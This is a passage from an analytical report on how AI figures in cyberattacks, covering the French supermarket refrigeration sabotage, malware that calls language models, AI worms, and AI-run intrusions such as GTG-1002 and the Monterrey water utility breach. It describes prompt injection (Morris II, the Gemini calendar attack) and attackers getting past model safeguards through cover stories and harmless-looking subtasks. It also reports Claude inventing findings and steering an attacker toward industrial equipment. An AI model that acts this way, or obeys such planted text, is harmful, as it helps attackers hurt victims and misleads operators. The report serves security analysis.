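If this is accurate, the interruption was longer than those in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, although on this account no customers lost power. Sabin does not identify the type of plant or the devices involved. She describes the break-in as "prompting" the shutdown, which could mean that the hackers stopped the plant or that managers did so as a precaution. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same hackers were behind the British and American attacks. These details are not enough to apply the removal test. A break-in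 that forces a plant to close does not require AI, and nothing in Sabin's account indicates that the hackers used it.

### French supermarkets

Frost builds up on a freezer's cold coil and blocks airflow, so the controller regularly pauses the cooling and, in many models, switches on an electric heater to melt the frost. The controller ends the defrost cycle when the coil reaches a set temperature or a time limit runs out. Without those limits, the heater can stay on and warm the food.

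On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers sabotaged the refrigeration in about 700 French shops. They took control of it through its web pages, started defrost cycles with no time limit and switched off the high-temperature alarms, according to the Paris prosecutor Laure Beccuau, quoted in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés*. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's account, adds that the attackers set the defrost temperatures high. Some units reached about 50 °C, and few staff would have been there on a Sunday night to notice.

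Shops had to throw away all affected food, even if it might have looked and smelled normal. AFP's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* reported on the first day that the attack had hit at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, about 30 Monoprix shops and others. CERT-FR later found that it had also hit small butchers, an abattoir and food factories. One Intermarché owner put her loss at €50,000, and the chain's parent group estimated its own at several million euros, according to El Cronista's *Hackearon las heladeras de cientos de supermercados en Francia*. These are early estimates, and multiplying one shop's loss by 700 would not give a reliable national total because the shops differ so much in size.

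The attack also seems to have started fires. CERT-FR counts at least 15, while Beccuau, speaking the same day, said there were about 20. A defrost heater that runs for hours next to plastic and packaging could plausibly start one. A separate thermostat wired into the heater's power supply could prevent this, like the float switch on a water tank. The fires suggest that some of the equipment lacked this safeguard or that the safeguard failed.

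At first, officials thought the attackers had exploited a flaw in software from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which had announced several serious flaws in the preceding months. Vincent Strubel, head of France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), later ruled this out before a Senate committee. He blamed basic failures, above all equipment connected directly to the internet and weak passwords, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. The Developpez.com article *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that more than 1,300 refrigeration control pages had been publicly reachable for months and that 85% used outdated software. The outdated software was also a danger, but if Strubel is right, updating it would not have stopped this attack.

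On 9 November the French government blamed the Revolutionary Guards, specifically a unit called Shahid Kaveh. CERT-FR identifies CyberAv3ngers, the name used in the Aliquippa attack, as one of that unit's public aliases. The government believes the same attack also hit small French hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. The main evidence for blaming Shahid Kaveh is that the attackers' servers were also searching for industrial equipment in a way that investigators associate with the unit. Investigators also found traces of Farsi, and an outlet linked to the unit publicised the supermarket attack a day later. These two clues are weaker, because anyone can leave a few words of Farsi to mislead investigators, and a propaganda outlet can publicise an attack that its own side did not carry out.

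France's position is much firmer than the American one on the July attacks. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot held the Revolutionary Guards directly responsible and promised European sanctions, as Cotidianul's *Franța acuză Iranul pentru atacul asupra frigiderelor din supermarketurile franceze* reports. Beccuau opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leader and two deputies and asked for international arrest warrants, but no court has convicted them.

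Similar attacks followed in early November in several other European countries. KultureGeek's *Piratage des frigos en supermarchés* reports that they hit more than 100 sites, including refrigeration used by French blood banks, and that nobody had definitely linked them to the October attack. Spoiled blood or vaccines would be more serious than spoiled food, which a supermarket can replace within days. Strubel had already told senators that his agency was working to protect medical refrigeration.

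Days after the October attack, no evidence had emerged that AI was used, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. CERT-FR's attribution a month later does not mention AI either. On that evidence, AI's role in the attack belongs under "absent or unnecessary".

### How much expertise the attackers needed

In their August warning, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop attack scripts for industrial equipment. Mueller made a similar point to Sabin. Hackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it, and a model can now do much of that reading. The claim is plausible, but the agencies published no measurement of the time saved or comparison with programmers working without a model.

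Writing a script is also only one part of an attack, and some attackers can skip it. The French refrigeration controllers had web pages designed for people to use, so an attacker who could reach one and guess its password needed to understand defrost settings, but not how to write code for an industrial controller. This took so little expertise that AI could not reduce it much.

Doing it at 700 sites in one night is harder. If one person took five minutes to change the settings at each site, the work would take:

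700 × 5 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 58 hours

A dozen people could finish that in about five hours. One person with an ordinary script could probably do it faster, since much of the equipment came from the same few manufacturers. A model might help write the script or adapt it to different software versions, but programmers have automated repetitive work on websites for decades.

CERT-FR reports that since at least June 2024, Shahid Kaveh has had scripts that can find, enter and control equipment from Siemens and two other manufacturers. The American warning about AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers came more than two years later. Nobody has publicly identified the unit as the group in that warning, and it may have used a model to write its earlier scripts too. But if it was responsible for the activity in both accounts, AI probably helped it improve a capability it already had.

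A model could save much more work for a group with no experience of industrial equipment. The group could find an exposed controller through a public search service, ask a model to explain it, and have the model correct the script until it worked. More groups could then be able to attack a water utility. A model could also help an experienced group move from one manufacturer's equipment to another's, as the agencies warned. The Siemens scripts therefore fit the "cheaper, faster or wider" category as preparation, but they are not yet known to have caused physical harm.

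As in Poland, the attackers needed little more than access to lock operators out of a controller. Security experts warned the Vermont operator that intruders might burst a pipe by repeatedly changing the water pressure, but that would require knowledge of that utility's pumps and pipes. Intruders have used AI for more than writing scripts, notably at Monterrey's water utility in Mexico, but there is no evidence from the July and October attacks that the intruders needed it.

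Exposed controllers make these attacks easier because an attacker can pick any target that turns up in a search, including a small town. Nate George, Braham's mayor, told NPR that the attackers were not after his town in particular, but after "the internet access points and the vulnerable technology". The US agencies pointed out that owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor may have set up the remote connection.

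Taking a controller off the public internet blocks this route whether a person or a model wrote the attack script. Owners had plenty of warning. Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos* reports that ANSSI has advised against direct exposure since 2014. CISA updated a warning about Iranian attacks on industrial equipment days before the July outages. But ANSSI cannot force supermarkets to follow its advice. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic protections but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

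Utilities connect their pumps so that a few people can look after many sites, and an operator who gives up remote access may have to drive out at night to check a tank. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept such technology out of his system because he lacked the time, money and expertise to keep it secure. Remote access is safer with a separate network and a second proof of identity, and it still avoids some of the driving, but someone has to pay for these protections and maintain them.

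## Malware that contains or calls a language model

Model-calling malware uses a language model after it reaches the victim's machine, unlike the AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers, which ran without one once somebody had finished them. The malware contains prompts (instructions in ordinary language) and sends them to a model, usually over the internet. It then acts on the text or code the model returns.

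To steal a hospital's staff records, a conventional program needs a rule, such as copying every file with "payroll" in its name. It will miss a file called "wages" unless its developer thought of that word. Stuxnet's preset conditions had the same limitation. A language model can read a list of file names and pick out the ones likely to contain staff records, even if the names are in another language.

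The other supposed advantage is disguise. Antivirus software often detects malware by matching it against known pieces of code, and a model can write the same function differently each time.

### LAMEHUG

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, investigated emails that targeted government authorities and delivered a program called LAMEHUG. The emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group also known as Fancy Bear (The Hacker News, 2025).

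The LAMEHUG malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim typed requests for pictures, it sent prompts to a model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reproduces two of these prompts. LAMEHUG used one to request Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and its network, and the other to request commands that would copy office documents, PDFs and text files from three folders. It ran the commands the model returned without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers.

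The prompts already named the folders and file types, so very little was left to the model. A programmer could have written the same commands into LAMEHUG, which would then not have needed to contact Hugging Face. The model's wording might vary enough to evade some antivirus software, but the theft did not depend on that. AI's role therefore belongs under "absent or unnecessary", although this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

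### PromptLock

In late August 2025, ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Two days later, it learned that the program was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory.

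*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts for each stage of an attack but relies on a language model to write most of its code. The program lists the victim's files, selects the sensitive ones, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and produces a ransom note. When a stage needs code, the model writes a script and the program runs it. The model then checks the log and suggests corrections if the script failed.

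Raz and colleagues prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and a hobbyist's small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each set contained ten sensitive files among a few hundred. They tried two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One has 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the other has 120 billion.

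| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified on all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Sensitive files identified on the controller | 38% | 48% |
| Success in extracting file contents, by machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Correct encryption code, when encryption ran | 1 of 8 runs | All runs |

The encryption stage worked in 85% of runs and the destruction stage in 95%. The larger model often refused to extract private information, but the attack continued with a less personal ransom note. Raz and colleagues used no special technique to bypass the models' safety training. Each prompt resembled an ordinary programming task, and the model never received the whole plan.

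The smaller model's encryption errors would be a serious problem for a criminal, who needs victims to believe they will get their files back if they pay. Attackers could usually adjust the decryption program to match the mistake, but in rare cases the encryption would be weak or the files would be lost for good. Conventional ransomware avoids such errors by carrying encryption code that its developers have tested.

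Raz and colleagues estimated that running the prototype through a commercial model would cost about $0.70 per machine. That is very little compared with most ransoms, but an extra copy of conventional ransomware costs almost nothing. They expect the main saving to come from replacing skilled operators. However, the prototype starts on an already infected machine and cannot spread or gain administrator rights, so it could not have carried out the early stages of an attack like the one on Change Healthcare.

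The controller test is also limited evidence of physical danger, because the program destroyed files on a stand-in computer with no pump or motor connected. Losing configuration files could stop a real plant, but the models were worst at recognising which files mattered on this machine.

### Malware in use and in development

Google's November 2025 report listed five families of malware with some AI feature. Attackers had used LAMEHUG (which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL), FRUITSHELL and QUIETVAULT in real operations, while PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX were experimental. FRUITSHELL's only AI feature is text meant to mislead AI-based security software. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' access tokens and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

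The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, malware that gets code from Google's Gemini model that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. The request looks harmless because many ordinary programs download files. Google thought one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. It had not seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

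PromptSpy, an Android program that ESET (2026) discovered, makes better use of a model. To stay open, it tries to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, but the steps differ between phones. PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Without a model, its developers would have had to prepare for each layout separately, so this function belongs in the "cheaper, faster or wider" category. PromptSpy's main function, giving attackers remote control of the phone, uses no AI. ESET had not detected PromptSpy on users' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept.

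In May, another edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that PromptSpy's developers had kept the goal separate from the fixed prompt, so they could probably use the same method for other tasks on the phone. It also described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that hackers linked to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both were written by AI but don't call a model. They contain harmless filler code to hide their real purpose. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

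The operations in these reports involved spying and theft, and none of the reports describes damage to equipment.

### Self-modifying malware before AI

Malware changed its own appearance long before language models existed. In 1990, a virus called 1260 encrypted most of its code and varied the short section that decrypted it. Later viruses rewrote all their code each time they copied themselves. One of them, Simile, appeared in 2002 and consisted mostly of code for rewriting itself.

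These programs followed rules such as replacing one instruction with two that have the same effect. If the rules are correct, the new version still works. A model can make more varied changes, but it can also introduce a mistake. One version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of producing a working program. The chance that 24 rewrites in a row all succeed is:

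0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%

The malware could keep an older copy as a backup, but antivirus software might recognise that copy. This problem had not yet arisen with PROMPTFLUX because its developer had disabled the function that replaced the old code. Google found that the program could not yet compromise a device or network.

Disguising a program's code also doesn't, by itself, stop security software from detecting what the program does. The decoy files that exposed the wiper at the Polish heat-and-power plant would have exposed a rewritten version too. Self-modification doesn't require a language model, though a model may help a developer who couldn't write a virus like Simile.

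### The cost of relying on a model

Malware that calls a commercial model stops working properly if the provider closes the account. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PromptSpy. Attackers can use stolen access keys rather than their own accounts, as LAMEHUG's operators probably did, and PromptSpy's operators can send it a new key without reinstalling it. People also trade keys on criminal markets. Xanthorox, a criminal service whose operators claimed it had its own private AI, ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

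Requests to an outside model may also reveal the malware. An office computer that contacts an AI service looks normal if staff use chatbots, but a computer at a pumping station would rarely need to contact one. If segmentation keeps the equipment network off the internet, malware on that network cannot reach an outside model.

Putting a model inside malware is difficult because models are large. The PromptLock program takes up about 10 megabytes, while the smaller of its two models takes up about 14 gigabytes. Raz and colleagues ran the models on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors. A typical PLC could not hold either model, so an attacker would need to take over a larger computer nearby.

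Attackers also cannot fully test code that a model has not written yet. A wrong command on an office computer may only fail to copy a file, but on a controller it could stop the process too early and alert the staff, which would ruin an attack meant to cause slow damage.

### A worm that brings its own model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that did not need a model provider. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another, as WannaCry did. This one used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with such a processor, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, sent their prompts to that computer, so no company could switch the worm off.

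For each target, the worm looked for weaknesses, chose an attack and changed its approach if the attack failed. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common flaws. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

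The worm spread much more slowly than WannaCry. Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half of the machines because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The researchers had deliberately put the flaws in the test network, which had no internal barriers. They did not design the worm to hide because they did not want to make it more useful to criminals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that segmentation and patching would still block the worm's routes.

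A conventional worm with ready-made attacks for all of these flaws might well have spread faster. But its developers would have had to choose the attacks in advance and send an update to add any more. Skilled people could also tailor an attack to each machine, though not to thousands of machines at once. The experiment therefore fits the "cheaper, faster or wider" category. It comes closer to "necessary" if the attacker wants the worm to keep inventing attacks without outside contact.

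### Morris II and the victim's own assistant

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a different kind of worm, which spreads as text. They named it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. Morris II targets AI assistants that read their owners' email and draft replies. An assistant's model receives both the owner's instructions and the contents of emails as text, and it can treat text in an email as an instruction. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

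An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI email assistant, which stores the email with the owner's other messages. When the assistant later drafts a reply to another email, it may retrieve the attacker's email as background. If it does, the model follows the planted instructions, copying them into the reply and adding private information from the mailbox. If the person who receives the reply has a similar assistant, the process can repeat. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with three models, using email assistants they had built for the experiment. They also hid the instructions in an image.

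The attacker's email contains no program for the computer to run, so it has no effect unless an AI assistant processes it. This attack requires AI, but stealing email and sending spam do not. In 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm mailed itself to its victims' contacts without AI, although it needed people to open an attachment.

Researchers have since found the same weakness in commercial products. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The attack did not copy itself, and there appears to be no well-documented outbreak of a worm like Morris II. QUIETVAULT also uses the victim's AI tools, but on a computer it has already infected, where an ordinary program could search for passwords.

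In August 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that instructions hidden in the title of a Google Calendar invitation could make Gemini operate household equipment. When the user asked Gemini to summarise the week's events and then thanked it, Gemini switched off the lights, opened the shutters or turned on the boiler in a real apartment. Google said it had added protections and knew of no attacker using the method.

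Of the ways these programs use a model, only getting an assistant to act on planted text strictly requires AI, and the victim supplies that AI. Someone who broke into the same smart home system could have turned on the boiler with ordinary commands. The harm therefore still falls under "cheaper, faster or wider", because AI only made it easier to cause, by letting the attacker send an invitation instead of breaking in. The possible damage depends on what the owner has connected to the assistant and which actions it can take without the owner's approval.

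## Break-ins operated by AI for a human, from espionage to Monterrey's water utility

LAMEHUG and PromptLock ran on the victim's computer and got commands from a model. An attacker can also give most of the work to an AI agent, which breaks into the victim's network from the attacker's own machines and changes its plan when a step fails. The best-documented intrusions of this kind ended in stolen data, but in one of them a model also tried to get into an industrial system at the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico.

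### Extortion with a programming agent

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

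The criminal set the goal and listed preferred techniques in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. The criminal also used the file to give Claude Code a cover story about testing networks under contract. Anthropic published simulated examples of the file, not the original, so readers cannot judge how much detail the criminal provided.

Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weak ones, so the victims were largely those it happened to find. Inside their networks, it collected passwords and decided which data to copy. It also suggested other disguises for its programs when antivirus software detected them.

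Claude also read each victim's stolen financial records and suggested how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It drafted "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the data, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the files to other criminals or threatening individuals named in them. Ransomware gangs have long looked up a victim's revenue before naming a price, but Claude could work from the victim's own accounts and do this for many victims quickly.

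The criminal did not encrypt any files, but ransom notes appeared when victims started their computers. Anthropic reports no cancelled treatment, delayed ambulances or other interrupted services. Patients whose records were stolen permanently lost their privacy. Someone with the same access could have released ransomware and caused disruption like that at hospitals in Mississippi and London, so the criminal's choice of method limited the damage more than any weakness of the model did.

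Anthropic has described Claude's independence in this campaign in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. A few months later the company wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude did the work at every stage while the criminal told it when to move to the next. Klein also said that one person could now do what had taken a team. On that account the campaign belongs under "cheaper, faster or wider", because criminals had already been stealing data and blackmailing its owners for years.

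### The espionage campaign called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

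People chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave the tasks to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, which is also how PromptLock's prompts got past the safety training of OpenAI's models. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences.

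Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. At certain points it had to stop for approval from the operators, who decided when to go from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take at the end.

The best-known figure from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but it did not define a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on the unit. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Taking the longer time for each, the operator's share was:

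20 ÷ (360 + 20) ≈ 5%

Measured by time, Claude did about 95% of that theft, but its share of the important decisions was much lower. The 80 to 90% figure is a reasonable rough description of who issued the commands across the campaign. It does not mean that the campaign was 80 to 90% of the way to running without people, because it still needed the operators to choose targets and give approvals. The same group could probably have carried out attacks without Claude, but more slowly and against fewer organisations.

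Anthropic also treats the attack's speed, which peaked at several operations a second, as proof that no person was directing each step. That is probably right, but ordinary scanning programs are even faster, so you can't tell a model from a script by speed alone. Better evidence of a model is that the attackers fed Claude large amounts of stolen data and got back comparatively little text, as one would expect if Claude was reading the data and picking out the useful parts.

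Claude made up findings, including passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. For spies, these errors mostly waste time. On an equipment network, an attacker who acts on a false finding might trip a safety system and reveal the intrusion, as the Triton attackers did through their own mistake.

### Why outsiders doubted Anthropic's account

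Security companies usually publish the traces an attacker leaves, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can check their own records for the same traces. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason, and that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign.

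Some critics went further. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could make these models more obedient than anyone else seemed able to. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that AI companies were using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating freely available models out of existence.

Anthropic says that it notified the authorities and shared information with industry partners and, where appropriate, with the organisations affected. This partly answers the complaint about missing evidence, since those organisations could compare Anthropic's account with their own records, but it doesn't help anyone else check the account. The attackers relied on common, freely available tools, so publishing a list of the traces they left might have caught few other intrusions, but a few server addresses would have let outsiders confirm that an attack had happened.

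The company sells AI for cyber defence and argues for regulation, so it gains something from a frightening report. But it was also admitting, against its own interest, that its product had broken into companies and government agencies and had invented some of its results. Stronger evidence that such a campaign was possible came a few months later from Mexico, where investigators did not have to rely on an AI company's word.

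### Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government bodies using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered the attacker's files, including a record of the instructions given to the models. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

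Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) cites Gambit's figure of 195 million stolen identities and tax records. Gambit counts nine agencies among the victims, whereas Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and the water utility.

The recovered files also give a better idea of how closely the attacker supervised the work. Check Point Research reports 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands carried out by AI, over 34 sessions:

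5,317 ÷ 1,088 ≈ 4.9 commands per prompt

So a person gave new instructions after about every five commands on average. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, AI took 83% of the steps, which is within the range Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. The two companies may have counted differently, but the comparison shows that a person can steer an attack fairly closely even when AI does more than 80% of it.

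The water utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Gambit asked Dragos to examine that part of the campaign. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts, and described its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

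The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and corrected them when they failed. The main program it wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 components, for jobs such as collecting passwords, searching databases and moving from one computer to another. Claude also turned a basic program for controlling the infected computers into a professional one within two days. GPT models had a smaller role, processing the stolen data and writing reports in Spanish.

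Dragos thinks this compressed days or weeks of programming into hours. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, many of which are described in public sources. The program's length is not evidence of its quality, since models write long programs easily.

While exploring the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between the equipment network and the office. The gateway had a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. The attacker had not asked about operational technology (OT) and showed no real knowledge of it. But Claude recognised what the gateway was, rated it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

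Claude's training could explain how it recognized the gateway as a useful target. Manufacturers publish manuals for such gateways, and security guides often describe links to industrial equipment as valuable targets. A model trained on both could combine the two when told to look for anything useful. An attacker who had never heard of the product could have searched for its name online, but might just as easily have overlooked it in a long list of servers. Dragos reports that Claude identified the gateway within hours of getting into the office network, and that people take considerably longer to do the same work.

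The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords, some based on information about the utility, and ran two automated rounds of login attempts. Every attempt failed because the right password was not on the list. The attacker then went back to stealing data from other systems.

Claude therefore got no further toward the utility's pumps than a login page. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network, and the attacker could not see how the utility ran its equipment. A few weeks earlier, attackers had stopped a turbine at the Polish heat-and-power plant after finding a controller that still had its factory-set password. Passwords seem to explain the different outcomes better than the use of AI does.

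A correct guess might have let the attacker read live measurements or even send commands, depending on how the utility had set up the platform. To cause a particular kind of damage, the attacker would still have needed the utility's own drawings and records.

Dragos thinks AI makes OT more visible to attackers who are already in an office network. It points out that far more attackers specialise in IT than in OT, and many of them could now come across industrial equipment and have AI identify it. But Dragos also says that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells software that monitors OT networks and recommends such monitoring in the same article, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. That makes its reassuring conclusion more credible.

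The removal test is hard to apply because the attempt on the gateway did no physical harm. A person could have found the gateway and guessed at the password with an ordinary script, but without Claude this attacker would probably never have tried. AI affected the choice of target as well as the speed of the work, so a water utility could face an attack from someone who had only wanted its customer records. The attempt was still not an unsanctioned agent action, because the Monterrey attacker had ordered a break-in and kept it going.

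### Six hundred firewalls

From 11 January to 18 February 2026, roughly the same weeks, another attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between a private network and the internet, so its settings can help an attacker understand the network behind it. Amazon's threat intelligence team discovered the campaign, and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, described it in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026).

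The attacker, apparently a Russian-speaking individual or small group looking for money, had left working files on a publicly accessible server. These included AI-generated attack plans, settings copied from victims' firewalls and the source code of the attacker's tools. The investigators concluded that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services, which they did not name.

Part of their evidence is the code itself. Its comments merely repeated the names of functions, and its author had put more effort into formatting than into making it work reliably. A careless human programmer might write the same code, so this is only suggestive, like the odd comments that CERT Polska found in the Polish wiper script. The attack plans and the record of how the attacker used the AI services are much stronger evidence. In one case the attacker sent an AI service a complete map of a victim's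 internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get into more systems.

The models in this campaign mostly planned and programmed, while a person ran the tools. The campaign therefore resembles GTG-1002 less than the phrase "AI-augmented" may suggest, and much of it counts as AI-written code. The attacker's own limits also mattered more. AWS found that the attacker could not fix a failed attack or find another way when conditions differed from the plan. Many targets had installed the relevant patches or closed the routes the plans relied on. In notes, the attacker called one victim's main systems "well-protected", and generally moved on to easier victims.

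Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that computers have separated what people can do from what they know how to do, and that AI is widening the gap. The firewall campaign fits this argument. According to AWS, the attacker had the tools of a well-funded team but did not understand them well enough to handle unexpected problems. An agent that could diagnose its own failures would partly make up for that lack of understanding.

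The attacker hardly needed AI for the first step, getting into the 600 firewalls. Their owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and the attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls themselves. In 2016, conventional malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices using a list of about 60 factory-set logins. The 600 firewalls also belonged to fewer than 600 organisations, because some owned several.

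AI probably helped the attacker more inside the networks. The attacker stole complete password databases from several organisations and tried to get into their backup servers. Criminals often destroy backups before they release ransomware, because a victim who can restore the files has less reason to pay. AWS thought the attacker might have been preparing a ransomware attack, but it reported no encrypted files or interrupted services.

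### How common such attacks are

The victims' records alone would have shown little about AI's role in these four campaigns. A victim's computer may record a login and a series of commands, but usually not whether a person, a script or a model sent them. Anthropic could see the requests on its own systems, and the investigators of the Mexican and firewall campaigns had the attackers' files. A careful attacker who runs a model privately might leave neither kind of evidence, so any count of AI-operated intrusions is likely to be too low.

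The best available base rate comes from Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company that counts cases in which criminals extort money from organisations. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a November Financial Times analysis reported in Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* (2026). Charl van der Walt, the company's head of security research, said that not all of these cases involved AI and that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

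This is a strict standard. The campaigns in Mexico and against the firewalls would not have met it either, because people kept giving instructions, nor would GTG-1002, because its operators had to approve the important steps. The finding is therefore compatible with widespread use of AI for parts of an attack. It also depends on what investigators could see. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026 reveals cybercrime is industrializing* describes research based on the company's own threat intelligence and on public sources, which make it easier to identify victims than to establish how a gang wrote its code.

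Extortion was growing quickly before agents could help with it. Adevărul gives Orange's totals as about 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. The average yearly growth over that period was:

(7,100 ÷ 1,500)^(1/5) ≈ 1.36, or 36% a year

At the pace of its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, 41% more than in 2025. That growth is only slightly above the earlier average, and AFP's *Cybersécurité* (2025) reports that the number of victims had already risen by 44.5% in the year to September 2025. Orange's figures up to September 2026 do not clearly show that AI had made extortion grow faster, though AI may have helped to sustain the growth.

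At least one reported case may contradict the claim that no attack was fully automated. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware operation driven by an AI agent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the agent carried out the intrusion by itself after someone deployed it. It got in through a known flaw in software for building AI applications. ITWeb's *AI-enabled attacks* (2026) also quotes Pieter Nel of the security company Sophos describing a recent attack as "almost completely autonomous", though he gave few details.

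Two such cases would be rare exceptions among thousands, and Orange may not have analysed either of them. Andre den Hond of the security company Arctic Wolf took much the same view in September. *SA firms urged to prep for more autonomous AI-driven orchestrated attacks* (Tredger, 2026) reports him as saying that real attacks had shown the method to be feasible but that most ransomware gangs did not yet use it.

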